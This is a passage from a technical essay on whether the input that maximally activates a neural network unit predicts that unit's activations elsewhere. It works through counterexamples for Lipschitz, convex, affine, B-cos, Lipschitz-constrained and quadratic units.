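| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 32 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 97% |

A small L helps with approximate prediction here. But the top-or-bottom question is guaranteed to have an answer everywhere only at L = 1, the lowest possible value, where the unit has to be a straight line. Theorem 5's condition is sufficient but not necessary for the question to be unanswerable.

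With more than one pixel, even the lowest possible L may not be enough. Geirhos and colleagues prove the Lipschitz result for one pixel and call the extension trivial, but extra pixels make the viewer's position worse. Consider two units that work on images of any size:

- the *brightest-pixel unit* returns 0.99 times the highest value in the image plus 0.01 times the average value;
- the *darkest-pixel unit* returns 0.99 times the lowest value in the image plus 0.01 times the average value.

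The brightest-pixel unit and the darkest-pixel unit both return 0 only for the all-black image and 1 only for the all-white image. Both also have L = 1, because changing every pixel by at most t changes the highest, lowest and average values by at most t. Yet on an image with one black and one white pixel, the brightest-pixel unit returns 0.995 and the darkest-pixel unit returns 0.005.

The same happens with most photographs of ordinary contrast. For a photograph whose pixel values run from 0.05 to 0.95, for example, the two units' activations differ by 0.89, so any decoder is off by at least 0.44 for one of the units. A photograph with both very dark and very bright pixels is almost as far as possible from the black image and from the white one, so the activations at those two images and a limit on slope together hardly constrain its activation.

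The bounds are loose partly because of the choice of distance. If one uses the Euclidean length of the change instead, the lowest possible L limits the activation of an image that is half black and half white to between 0.29 and 0.71. This interval is narrower, but the activation could still be in either the upper or lower half of the unit's range.

### Piecewise affine and monotone units

A unit is piecewise affine if the cube can be divided into pieces on each of which the unit is affine. The paper's definition doesn't limit the number of pieces or require the unit to be continuous. Taken literally, it includes every function, because each piece can be a single point. The paper's proof doesn't need such a broad definition, and neither do the examples above, since the networks u and v are continuous and have two pieces each. So for one pixel, knowing the number of pieces helps determine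 the unit's other values only if there is just one piece.

A monotone unit is one whose activation never falls when pixels get brighter, or never rises when they do. If the activation never falls, an all-white image maximizes it and an all-black image minimizes it, so every such unit can have the same two pictures, however much its other values differ. (A unit that ignores some of the pixels has other maximizing inputs as well.) For a unit known to be monotone, the pictures therefore show only the direction of the response.

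If a function is monotonic, measuring it at one input usually bounds its values at others. For example, if a unit's activation never falls as pixels brighten and is 0.3 for some grey image, it is at most 0.3 for every image that is darker throughout. Monotonicity adds no such bound when the measured value is the function's minimum or maximum, because every function's values lie between those two anyway.

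Monotonicity doesn't guarantee a small average error either. The functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ from the previous section are both monotone, so the average error is still at least 0.41 on one of them. Raising the exponent to 100 increases this bound to 0.49.

Geirhos and colleagues treat each assumption separately, which leaves open whether several together might succeed. The brightest-pixel and darkest-pixel units show that the assumptions considered so far fail even in combination. Both units are continuous, piecewise affine and monotone with L = 1. They are also ReLU networks, because the larger of two numbers is x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and one can find the largest of many by comparing them in pairs, then comparing the larger numbers from each pair, and so on. For a photograph with 150,528 numbers this takes about 300,000 neurons, fewer than the 802,816 values in GoogLeNet's largest layer.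 And every network with activations between 0 and 1 minimizes an expected loss on some distribution, so these two do as well. A viewer who knows all five things about a unit still can't tell whether a typical photograph activates it strongly or hardly at all.

### Convex units

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. This excludes the darkest-pixel unit and also v, which rises early and then levels off. Along the straight path from the minimizing input to the maximizing input, a convex unit's values can't rise above the straight line between its two extreme values, which seems to halve the room for disagreement about them.

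Theorem 3 therefore gives a smaller bound, a quarter of the range. For one pixel with activation 0 at black and 1 at white, the two functions in the proof are a straight line from 0 to 1 and a function that stays at 0 until brightness 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1. At 0.5 they differ by half the range, so any single estimate there is off by at least a quarter of the range for one of them. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that convexity might improve the guaranteed error from half of the range to a quarter, but no further.

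In fact it doesn't improve the worst case at all. Replace their pair with

x and x¹⁰⁰.

The functions x and x¹⁰⁰ are both convex in the brightness x, with a single minimum at black and a single maximum at white. They differ most where 100x⁹⁹ = 1, at a brightness of about 0.955. There x¹⁰⁰ is still below 0.01, so the functions differ by 0.945 and any decoder is off by at least 0.47 for one of them. Larger exponents bring this minimum error arbitrarily close to 0.5. A convex function can't rise above the straight line from its minimum to its maximum, which restricts the activation tightly near black but allows almost its full range near white.

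Convexity does help on average, at least for a single pixel. The activation at brightness x lies between 0 and x, so the best prediction is x/2, which is off by at most x/2, or at most 0.25 when averaged over all brightness values. The pair x and x¹⁰⁰ shows that no decoder can guarantee an average error much below that. Without convexity, the lowest average error a decoder could guarantee would be close to 0.5. Convexity also partly settles whether an activation is nearer the unit's maximum or minimum, because below a brightness of 0.5 every convex unit with these extremes is nearer its minimum.

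This advantage fades as the number of pixels grows. The brightest-pixel unit and a unit that raises the image's average pixel value to the hundredth power are both convex and monotone, with a single minimum at black and a single maximum at white. But for a photograph with an average value of 0.5 and one white highlight, the brightest-pixel unit returns more than 0.99 and the other unit returns less than 10⁻³⁰.

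If an image's d values are random and independent, the highest is d/(d + 1) on average, which is 1/2 for one value, 3/4 for three and practically 1 for a photograph. The average error that a decoder can't avoid rises with it, from about 0.25 for one value to 0.37 for three and almost 0.5 for a photograph. For realistic images, knowing that the function is convex therefore barely helps the viewer, even on average.

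### Affine units on a box

An affine unit with several pixels takes a weighted sum of their values and adds a constant:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + c.

In a linear unit, each pixel contributes separately, so the maximizing input is easy to find. Every pixel with a positive weight is 1 and every pixel with a negative weight is 0. The minimizing input swaps these values. Both inputs are corners of the cube of possible images.

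The pictures therefore reveal the sign of every weight but not its size. The difference between the two activations equals the sum of the sizes of all the weights, and the minimum activation determines c once the weights are known. For a photograph of 150,528 values, the function has 150,528 weights and a constant, but the visualization gives only the signs of the weights and these two equations.

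For two pixels, compare

0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂.

Both units have their minimum, 0, at (0, 0) and their maximum, 1, at (1, 1). But for the image (1, 0), their activations are 0.9 and 0.1, so the correct answers to the top-or-bottom question are opposite. Any decoder is off by at least 0.4 for one of the units. With weights of 0.999 and 0.001, it is off by at least 0.499.

Suppose one unit mostly averages the top half of an image and another mostly averages the bottom half, each with a tiny positive weight on the remaining pixels. Both units have the same maximizing input, a plain white image, so visualizing it does not distinguish them. Yet a photograph of bright sky above dark ground brings the first unit close to its maximum and the second close to its minimum.

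This example contradicts a detail in the paper. Theorem 6, which Geirhos and colleagues prove for two pixels, gives the bound of half the range only if each of the two extreme images has one black pixel and one white pixel. The earlier toy unit 3x₁ − x₂ meets this condition, with its maximum of 3 at (1, 0) and its minimum of −1 at (0, 1). The unit x₁ − 3x₂ + 2 has the same maximum and minimum at the same images, but returns 0 for the image (1, 1), where the toy unit returns 2.

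A minimizing input of (0, 0) can also leave the weights undetermined, although the proof treats the unit as fully recoverable in this case because the constant c must equal m. The constant is known, but if the maximizing input is (1, 1), the only other information is that w₁ + w₂ = M − m, which is one equation for two weights. The pair with weights 0.9 and 0.1 satisfies it in either order. The two cases can't differ in how much is recoverable, because replacing x₂ by 1 − x₂, which amounts to viewing that pixel as a negative, turns one case into the other without changing how much the viewer knows.

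The limit holds for every combination of signs, as long as neither weight is zero, which leaves fewer exceptions than the printed theorem and its proof suggest. Theorem 7, the corresponding result for the top-or-bottom question, has the same error. The table's "No" for affine units is correct.

Knowing that a unit is affine does help on average, and unlike knowing that it is convex, it still helps as images get larger. If the pixel values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the halfway guess is off by at most a quarter of the range on average, for any affine unit with any number of pixels. The average error is largest for a unit that reads a single pixel. Pixel values in photographs are not distributed this way, though, and the example of sky and ground shows that the error can stay large when neighbouring pixels vary together.

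Much of this is due to the shape of the allowed set. A separate limit on each pixel pushes every pixel to 0 or 1, however small its weight, so the maximizing image doesn't show differences in the weights' sizes. A limit on the image's overall magnitude, like the one Erhan and colleagues used, preserves those differences. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their negative results for affine units depend on per-pixel limits.

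## For which functions does the maximizing input reveal the rest?

Geirhos and colleagues found that the maximizing input reveals the rest of the function, without qualification, for only two of the classes they examined: constant units, and affine units with a single pixel as input. Their Theorem 8 proves that some decoder predicts every unit in these classes exactly, at every input.

If a unit's highest and lowest activations are equal, the unit is constant, and the viewer doesn't need to know this beforehand. An affine unit with one pixel, f(x) = wx + c, has two unknowns, and the two known points determine both. For example, if the unit returns 0.2 at black and 0.9 at white, it must return 0.55 at brightness 0.5. The pictures show only whether the activation rises or falls with brightness, because such a unit always has its extremes at black and white. Once that direction is known, the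 two activations determine w and c.

Geirhos and colleagues take this as a hint that the assumptions have to be very strong. Either a class is so simple that a visualization reveals everything about each function in it, or the visualization reveals hardly anything. But the result also depends on which images the search may use, and changing that set gives a much larger class of functions for which the maximizing input reveals the rest.

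### Affine units on a ball

Pixel values are now measured from mid-grey, so dark pixels are negative and a plain grey image is the zero image. The search covers every image x whose Euclidean length |x| is at most r. These images form a ball, whereas limiting each pixel separately would give a box. An affine unit is f(x) = w·x + c, where w·x is the weighted sum of the pixels and c is the unit's activation for plain grey.

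The weighted sum equals |w| |x| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the image and the weights. It is highest when the image is as long as the limit allows and points in the same direction as the weights, and lowest when the image points the opposite way. With b for the maximizing input, a for the minimizing input, and M and m for their activations, this gives

b = r w/|w|, a = −b, M = c + r|w|, m = c − r|w|.

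Adding the last two equations gives c = (M + m)/2, and subtracting them gives |w| = (M − m)/(2r). The direction of the weights is b/r, so

w = (M − m) b / (2r²).

For a unit with weights (0.4, 0.3), constant 0.5 and r = 1, the weights have length 0.5, so the search returns b = (0.8, 0.6) with M = 1 and m = 0. From these the viewer calculates c = 0.5 and w = (1 − 0)(0.8, 0.6)/2 = (0.4, 0.3), which together determine the whole function. The prediction for the image (0.6, −0.8) is 0.24 − 0.24 + 0.5 = 0.5, which is exact, as are the predictions for all other images.

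The minimizing picture here is the negative of the maximizing one, so only its activation, m, adds information. Without m, we couldn't distinguish a unit with |w| = 0.5 and c = 0.5 from one with |w| = 0.1 and c = 0.9. The maximizing picture alone is enough to rank all images by activation, because a higher b·x always means a higher activation. It also shows whether f(x) is nearer M or m, since f(x) is nearer M exactly when b·x is positive.

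When inputs are limited to a box, as in the previous section, the maximizing image reveals only the signs of the weights. With two pixels that each range from −1 to 1, the corner (1, 1) is the maximizing image for a quarter of all weight directions, and changing the direction within that quarter doesn't change the image. When inputs are limited to a ball, each point on the surface is the maximizing image for exactly one weight direction, so any change in direction changes the image.

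Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. An affine unit whose input is a photograph of 150,528 values has 150,529 unknowns. A point on the surface of the ball supplies 150,527 numbers, and M and m supply the other two.

Geirhos and colleagues mention this exception in a remark in their appendix. They note that for affine functions on unbounded inputs, the arg max is proportional to the weights (though the search needs some other limit, or it never ends), and that regularization, meaning an added penalty on the image, could make prediction reliable even on a box. With a penalty, the search maximizes

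f(x) − (λ/2)|x|²

and stops at x = w/λ, provided that point lies in the box. A viewer who knows λ can then read off the size of the weights as well as their direction. For the example unit and λ = 1, the search stops at (0.4, 0.3), where the activation is 0.75. Since w·x is 0.25 there, c must be 0.5, and one image with one activation has determined the unit. If λ is only 0.2, the best point would be (2, 1.5), which is outside the box. The search ends at (1, 1) instead, and the picture again hides the sizes of the weights.

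The result on the ball still holds approximately when the search is imperfect. If the search reaches an activation 99 percent of the way from the grey image's activation to the true maximum, the image it finds can be up to about 8 degrees from the true maximizing image. The resulting predictions are wrong by at most about 7 percent of the range. No such worst-case guarantee was possible for the classes in the previous section.

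Real images have to lie in the cube, and the largest ball around mid-grey that fits inside it has a radius of 0.5. For a photograph of 150,528 values, that means a typical departure from grey of 0.0013 per value, about a third of one brightness step on an ordinary screen. The maximizing image would therefore look plain grey until someone raised its contrast. Weights found this close to grey apply across the whole cube if the unit is affine, but may not hold elsewhere if it isn't.

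The link between a linear detector and its best input predates activation maximization. In vision science, a cell's receptive field is the region and pattern of light to which it responds. *Receptive fields and the optimal stimulus* (Stork and Levinson, 1982), published in *Science*, discussed how the receptive field relates to the best stimulus.

There is little reason to search for the maximum of an artificial unit already known to be affine. Its gradient is w at every image, so one gradient calculation gives all the weights, and for a unit in the first layer one can read them from the network. Researchers who record from living cells can do neither. The standard method in the textbook *Theoretical Neuroscience* (2000) is to present random noise and average the stimuli that preceded the cell's spikes. With this kind of noise, the average is proportional to the weights that best predict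 the firing rate linearly. This method doesn't require finding the stimulus that maximizes the response.

### One direction and a response curve

Many units are not affine but still depend on a single weighted sum:

f(x) = g(w·x + c).

The response curve g turns the sum into an activation. If g always rises, the image with the largest sum also has the largest activation, so on a ball the maximizing input still points along the weights. A viewer who knows g can find the sums that produce M and m, then apply the affine formulas to those sums.

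With the logistic curve g(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), weights (4, 3), c = 0 and r = 1, the search finds b = (0.8, 0.6), M = 0.993 and m = 0.007. The corresponding sums are 5 and −5, so w = 10 × (0.8, 0.6)/2 = (4, 3). This recovery is exact in principle, but where the curve flattens out, a tiny error in the activation becomes a large error in the weights. For example, an M of 0.999 instead of 0.993 would correspond to a sum of 6.9 instead of 5.

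If the viewer knows that the curve rises but not its shape, they can still work out the direction from the picture, and with it the order of all images by activation, but not the activations themselves. The following three units all have b = (0.8, 0.6), a = (−0.8, −0.6), M = 1 and m = 0 on the ball of radius 1. The first is the affine unit from before, and the other two apply the earlier curves u¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − u)¹⁰ to its output u.

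| Image | Affine unit, u | Late-rising unit, u¹⁰ | Early-rising unit, 1 − (1 − u)¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For this class of functions, a viewer who sees the maximizing input can always tell which of two photographs activates the unit more. Geirhos and colleagues don't test ranking, and the same viewer would fail all three versions of their prediction test. Even the loosest version is too hard, because the activation at (1, 0) is nearer the minimum for the late-rising unit and nearer the maximum for the early-rising one.

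Knowing the curve isn't always enough either, because it may have a flat part, as ReLU does for every negative sum. Suppose two ReLU units on the ball of radius 1 have weights in the same direction, one with |w| = 1 and c = 0, and the other with |w| = 5 and c = −4. Both have M = 1 at the same image and m = 0 at many images. But for an image of length 1 about 37 degrees from b, where cos θ is 0.8, the first unit returns 0.8 and the second returns 0. The viewer would also need to know c or one more activation from the rising part of the curve.

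The conclusion fails more badly if the unit has two peaks. For example, on the ball of radius 1, a unit that returns the larger of x₁ and 0.99x₂ has its maximum activation, 1, at (1, 0). Its activation at (0, 1) is almost as high, 0.99, but the maximizing input doesn't reveal this. A viewer who assumed the unit was affine and knew its maximum and its true minimum, −0.70, would predict an activation of 0.15 at (0, 1).

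The minimizing picture can partly test the assumption that a unit has one direction and a curve that always rises. If the assumption holds, the minimizing picture must be the exact negative of the maximizing picture. The two-peaked unit fails this test because its lowest point is at about (−0.70, −0.71), not (−1, 0). But a unit can pass the test and still violate the assumption, because adding a second peak anywhere between the extremes, slightly lower than M, changes neither picture.

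In neuroscience, *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* (Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, 2003) makes a weaker assumption. It models a neuron as selective for a small number of directions among very many, and allows its response within those directions to be arbitrarily nonlinear. If two directions matter, the response depends only on the input's position in a plane. A maximizing input is one point in that plane, which isn't enough to determine the plane or the response across it. Sharpee and colleagues instead look for the relevant directions statistically, using a neuron's responses to natural stimuli.

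### A preferred input and a known fall-off

Some functions have a peak inside the allowed set. Suppose a unit's activation depends only on how far an image is from a preferred input p:

f(x) = h(|x − p|),

where h falls steadily as the distance grows. If p is an allowed image, the search returns it, so b = p. A viewer who knows h can then calculate f(x) = h(|x − b|) for every image, without M or m. The shape of the allowed set no longer matters, because no limit stops the search before it reaches the peak. Of all the positive cases, this one comes closest to what people usually mean when they say that a picture shows what a unit detects.

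Whether the maximizing input reveals the rest of the function depends entirely on knowing how fast the activation falls with distance from that input. Suppose an image has two pixels, each between 0 and 1, the maximizing input is p = (0.8, 0.6), and the activation at distance t from p follows the bell-shaped curve h(t) = exp(−t²/(2σ²)) with width σ. The image (0.8, 0.1) is 0.5 away from p, so its activation is 0.61 if σ is 0.5 but 0.000004 if σ is 0.1. The maximizing input and M are the same for both widths.

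A viewer who knows that the curve is bell-shaped can calculate the missing width, σ, from the minimum activation, m. The allowed image farthest from p is black, (0, 0), at a distance of 1, and for σ = 0.5 its activation is 0.135. This method rarely works for photographs. With 150,528 values per image, some allowed image is always at least 194 away from p, so m is practically zero unless the bell is very wide. A viewer who sees a minimum near zero therefore learns only that the bell is not very wide.

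If the viewer knows only that the activation falls with distance from the maximizing image, they can rank other images by activation but can't determine the activations themselves, as with an unknown response curve.

The preferred input may also lie outside the allowed set. The search stops at the same image, (1, 0.6), for both p = (1.5, 0.6) and p = (2, 0.6). A viewer who knows h can work out from M how far p is from this image, which is enough to locate p because only one pixel is at its limit. If both pixels are at their limits, p could be anywhere on an arc around the corner.

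A second peak makes the viewer's predictions worse here than for a single-direction unit. If the unit with σ = 0.1 also has a peak of height 0.99 at (0.2, 0.2), the search for the maximum still ends at (0.8, 0.6), and the viewer predicts an activation of practically zero at (0.2, 0.2) instead of 0.99. Knowing the minimum doesn't reveal the second peak, because both the one-peaked and the two-peaked unit are practically zero far from their peaks. Such units are plausible. Geirhos and colleagues quote Olah and co-authors' observation that neural networks often contain "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

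### Networks that reward alignment

A typical unit deep in a network is a single-direction unit with a known curve, ReLU, when treated as a function of the activations in the layer below. The positive results therefore hold from one layer to the next. They do not automatically carry over from pixels to a deep unit, because the search changes the image, and the activations in the layer below are complicated functions of the image.

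Geirhos and colleagues see two ways forward: abandoning activation maximization, or making much stronger assumptions about the network, for instance by building in more linearity. B-cos networks are an existing attempt at building in structure. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replace each weighted sum by

|x| × |cos θ|ᴮ × (the sign of cos θ),

where x is the input to the unit and θ is the angle between x and the unit's weights. The length of the weights plays no part. B is a number that the designer chooses, often 2. For B = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum with weights of length 1. Larger values penalize poor alignment: at an angle of 45 degrees, the output is 71 percent of its maximum for B = 1, 50 percent for B = 2 and 3 percent for B = 10.

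The output of a B-cos unit can never exceed |x|, and it equals |x| only if the input points in the same direction as the weights. For a single unit and inputs of fixed length r, the maximizing input therefore reveals everything about the unit. The direction of the weights is b/r, the designer has fixed B, and M = r and m = −r for any weights. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, call the optimal weights "angular prototypes" because an input scores highly if its direction is similar to theirs.

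The fixed length is essential because the ceiling |x| rises with the length of the input. Under per-pixel limits, a longer image at a worse angle can produce a higher output than an aligned one. Suppose B = 2 and a unit with weights (0.8, 0.6) sees two pixels, each from 0 to 1. The longest aligned image, (1, 0.75), gives 1.25, but the white image, (1, 1), gives 1.39. White also maximizes a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8), again giving 1.39, and both units have their minimum of 0 at black. Their visualizations are therefore the same, although the units return different values, 0.64 and 0.36, for the image (1, 0). B-cos networks reduce this problem but don't remove it. They encode each colour value v together with its complement 1 − v, so the longest possible image is only 1.41 times as long as the shortest.

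In the 2022 paper's image classifiers, each unit consists of two B-cos transforms and outputs the larger result, so it has two preferred directions. Because the length of the weights doesn't affect the output, both peaks have the same height for inputs of a given length, and the search returns one of them by chance.

For deep units, Böhle and colleagues prove something different. A B-cos network without added constants computes

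f(x) = W(x) x,

where W(x) is a list of weights, one for each input value, that depends on the image. The equation is exact, and a picture of W(x) often looks strikingly like the object in the image. But W(x) changes from image to image, so the weights at the maximizing input don't give the activation anywhere else. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to networks that process graphs, likewise describes the weights as measuring alignment for the given input. The form of the equation doesn't narrow down the function either. One can write any function that is 0 at the zero image this way, by choosing W(x) = f(x) x/|x|².

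Training that pushes a deep network's output up should also push all its weights towards alignment, because each unit's output has an upper bound, and the network reaches its own upper bound only if every unit is aligned with its input. This is a reasonable account of what training encourages, but it doesn't prove anything about the maximizing input of a finished network. Two units in the same layer with different weight directions can't both be aligned with the same input, so no image reaches the upper bound of a network with such layers. The image that maximizes a deep unit is a compromise, and its high activation may come more from long signal vectors in the layers below than from good alignment.

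In a B-cos version of the image classifier DenseNet-121, Böhle and colleagues found neurons specific to wheels, faces or eyes, and checked the top 100 images for each neuron by hand. They stress that these neurons respond to the same concept across changes in colour, size and pose, rather than simply matching a fixed pattern. This makes the neurons more useful to the network, but it also means that they are not single-direction units in pixel space, so one maximizing image can't represent all the images that activate them.

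The main quantitative test evaluates explanations of individual images. The network receives a grid of images from different classes, and the score is the share of positive contributions to a class that falls in the correct cell. On three-by-three grids, a B-cos version of ResNet-50 scored 90.2 percent in the 2023 paper, 63 points more than a widely used explanation method scored on the ordinary network. This is strong evidence that W(x) locates what matters in a given image, but the test doesn't measure whether the maximizing image can be used to predict the activation for a new one. *FaCT* (2025) also uses W(x) to explain individual images, combining B-cos layers with sparse autoencoders to trace which concepts contribute to a decision.

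The price in accuracy has fallen. In the 2022 experiments, higher values of B lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, from 93.8 percent at B = 1.25 to 92.4 percent at B = 2.5, and B-cos networks took up to 60 percent longer to train and run. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, convert ordinary trained networks into B-cos networks and then train them further. Their results on ImageNet include these:

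| Network | Ordinary | B-cos, trained from scratch | B-cos, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, improved training | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| Smallest vision transformer | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Largest vision transformer with convolutional first layers | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% |

Five of the twelve converted networks beat their ordinary counterparts, although the extra training may explain part of the gain. The best ordinary network in the comparison lost 3.6 points. The conversion also lets the length of the weights affect a unit's output. At a fixed input length, a single unit still peaks when the input and the weights are aligned, but the height of the peak now depends on the weights, so the viewer needs M again.

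### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Limits on steepness carry over from single layers to deep units. If one layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most K₁ and the next by at most K₂, the two together can stretch it by at most K₁K₂. In ordinary networks this product is usually far above the network's true maximum. Designers can avoid the problem by limiting every layer to a factor of at most 1, so that the product of the limits is also 1. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses this approach to get a meaningful guarantee for the whole network.

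*LipNeXt*, a design by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), consists mostly of operations that preserve length. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel filter preserves the length of every input only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so *LipNeXt* shifts some channels sideways, up or down instead of using ordinary image filters. Its response curve takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged.

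The guarantee applies to hidden units as well as to the final output, because any stack of such layers also has a constant of at most 1. For every unit f and any two images x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y|.

This solves one problem from the previous section, that a viewer could hardly ever know a unit's Lipschitz constant. With the constant known, a viewer can use a visualization to bound the activation for a new image x. It is at least M − |x − b| and at most m + |x − a|, as well as between m and M. If the distance from x to b is less than half the unit's range, the activation must therefore be closer to M than to m.

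How much this guarantee helps depends on how the unit's range compares with the distances between images. If an image is farther than M − m from both a and b, the guarantee adds nothing, and the unit's activation on it could be anywhere from m to M. If a unit's activations span a range of 10, the only images certain to have activations nearer M than m are those within a distance of 5 of the maximizing input. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, a distance of 5 changes each value by about three brightness steps out of 255, which would be hard to see. Two photographs that differ by a quarter of the full brightness range in every value are 97 apart.

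Designers of these networks also want the guarantee because it certifies that no small change to an image can alter the network's decision. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the certificate depends on the margin, the gap between the highest class score and the next. For a two-class network with output f(x) and Lipschitz constant K, the decision can't change within a distance of |f(x)|/K from x. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of such networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that the certificate takes only a single run of the network.

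Lipschitz networks lose much more accuracy than B-cos networks. The best *LipNeXt* model for ImageNet has about two billion parameters and classifies 57.0 percent of images correctly. For 41.2 percent of images, the answer is correct and guaranteed to stay the same under any change of length 36/255, which is as large as changing a single colour value by a seventh of its range. Earlier Lipschitz networks reached at most 52.3 percent accuracy. The loss is smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy is 92.7 percent when training includes synthetic images.

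A second model, trained to withstand changes of length 1, classified 41.0 percent of ImageNet images correctly but had certificates for only 22.4 percent. For nearly half of the images it got right, the margin was too small to rule out a different answer after a change of length 1. Since photographs are often tens of units apart, this suggests that class scores vary much less between photographs than a constant of 1 allows. If hidden units behave similarly, we can infer little from the constant about their activations on most photographs, even though the guarantee holds for every one of them.

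## What does the maximum say about inputs close to it?

If a unit has a known Lipschitz constant L, its activation at distance t from the maximizing input b is at least M − Lt, where M is the maximum activation. A better guarantee holds close to b if the unit is smooth and b lies inside the allowed set rather than on its edge. The gradient at b must then be zero, since otherwise a small step along the gradient would raise the activation above M. How quickly the activation can fall near b therefore depends on how quickly the gradient can grow from zero.

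### A limit on curvature

Suppose the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance:

|∇f(x) − ∇f(y)| ≤ K|x − y| for all images x and y.

The slope is 0 at b and at most Ks at a distance s from b. Adding up the slopes along the straight path from b to an image x at distance t gives

M − Kt²/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ M.

The possible fall in activation is proportional to the square of the distance from the maximum, so it is safe to predict an activation of about M at very small distances. If R = M − m is the unit's range, the guarantee is uninformative at distances of t₀ = √(2R/K) or more, because no activation can be more than R below M.

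| Distance from b, as a share of t₀ | Fall that the limit on curvature allows, as a share of the range |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 71% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% |

At distances up to 71 percent of t₀, the activation must be nearer M than m. The bell-shaped unit of the previous section, with width σ and a peak of 1, has its greatest curvature, 1/σ², at the peak. The viewer can therefore be sure that the unit's activation is in the upper half of its range out to a distance of σ, but can be sure of nothing beyond 1.41σ. The unit's true activation at 1.41σ is 0.37.

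Photographs are rarely this close together. The two example photographs in the previous section are 97 apart, and the guarantee would cover that distance only if K were below about 0.0002 times the range.

The guarantee also fails in two common situations. First, limits on pixel values often push the maximizing input to the edge of the cube, where the slope need not be zero. The toy unit 3a − b has no curvature, yet its activation falls linearly from its maximum at the corner (1, 0). Second, a ReLU network has no curvature inside its affine pieces, but its slope can change abruptly where two pieces meet, so no finite K applies. Such a network can have a pointed peak, as 1 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x) does at x = 0.5. The guarantee is exact only for networks with smooth response curves, and even then the viewer has to know K, which the picture doesn't show.

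### Quadratic units

K describes only the sharpest direction. An activation may plunge in one direction from the peak and hardly change in another. For units that are quadratic functions of the image, we can calculate exactly how much of this the maximizing input hides. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, worked out the theory for models of neurons in the visual cortex. A quadratic unit computes

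g(x) = ½ xᵀHx + w·x + c,

where H is a symmetric table of weights, one for each pair of pixels. As with affine units on a ball, pixel values are measured from mid-grey, and here every input has the same length r. The theory matters beyond this class, because a smooth unit is approximately quadratic close to its maximum.

Take w = 0 and c = 0 first. For any table H with N rows, there are N images of length 1, all at right angles to one another, that H merely rescales. These are its eigenvectors v₁, …, v_N, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ … ≥ μ_N. If an image consists of an amount a₁ of v₁, an amount a₂ of v₂ and so on, the unit returns

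½(μ₁a₁² + μ₂a₂² + … + μ_N a_N²).

The squares a₁², …, a_N² always add up to r². The activation is therefore highest when the whole image goes into v₁, and lowest when it goes into v_N, so b = rv₁ and a = rv_N. Turning the image from b towards another eigenvector v_i by an angle α changes the activation to

M − ½r²(μ₁ − μ_i) sin²α.

The second derivative of the activation with respect to the distance travelled is μ_i − μ₁ at the peak. The activations M and m give μ₁ and μ_N respectively, but not the eigenvalues in between.

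Consider two units with r = 1 and the same three eigenvectors. The *tolerant unit* has eigenvalues 4, 3.9 and −1, and the *strict unit* has eigenvalues 4, −0.9 and −1. Both have their maximum of 2 at v₁ and their minimum of −0.5 at v₃. Between v₁ and v₂ they part company:

| Angle from v₁ towards v₂ | Tolerant unit | Strict unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10° | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| 30° | 1.99 | 1.39 |
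| 60° | 1.96 | 0.16 |
| 90° | 1.95 | −0.45 |

At 10 degrees, a decoder can keep its error below 0.04 for both units, but at v₂ its error is at least 1.2 for one of them, or 48 percent of the range. The second derivatives along v₂ at the maximum are −0.1 and −4.9, so the two units' responses fall off at very different rates even close to the maximum, but the maximizing input doesn't show this difference.

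A quadratic unit without a linear term also has a second, equal maximum at the photographic negative of b, because squaring removes the sign. The picture of b doesn't show this, and a viewer who assumed the unit was affine would expect its minimum there.

The visualization determines a smaller part of the unit as the number of pixels grows. For a photograph of 150,528 values, H contains about 11 billion separate weights, while the two images and their activations supply about 300,000 numbers. If all the middle eigenvalues are close to μ₁, the unit returns almost M for nearly every randomly chosen image of length r, and if they are all close to μ_N, it returns almost m. The visualization is the same in both cases, so on nearly all such images any decoder is wrong by nearly half the range for one of the two units.

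With a linear term, the maximizing input also depends on the length of the images. The linear part dominates for very short images, so b points along w, and b approaches the first eigenvector as the images get longer. For example, the unit 2x₁² + x₂ has its maximum at (0, r) for any length r up to 0.25, but at length 1 it has two maxima, (0.97, 0.25) and (−0.97, 0.25). The researcher's choice of length can therefore produce quite different pictures of the same unit. Berkes and Wiskott set r to the average length of the inputs, but they warn that the optimal input may still be atypical.

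### Directions in which the activation hardly changes

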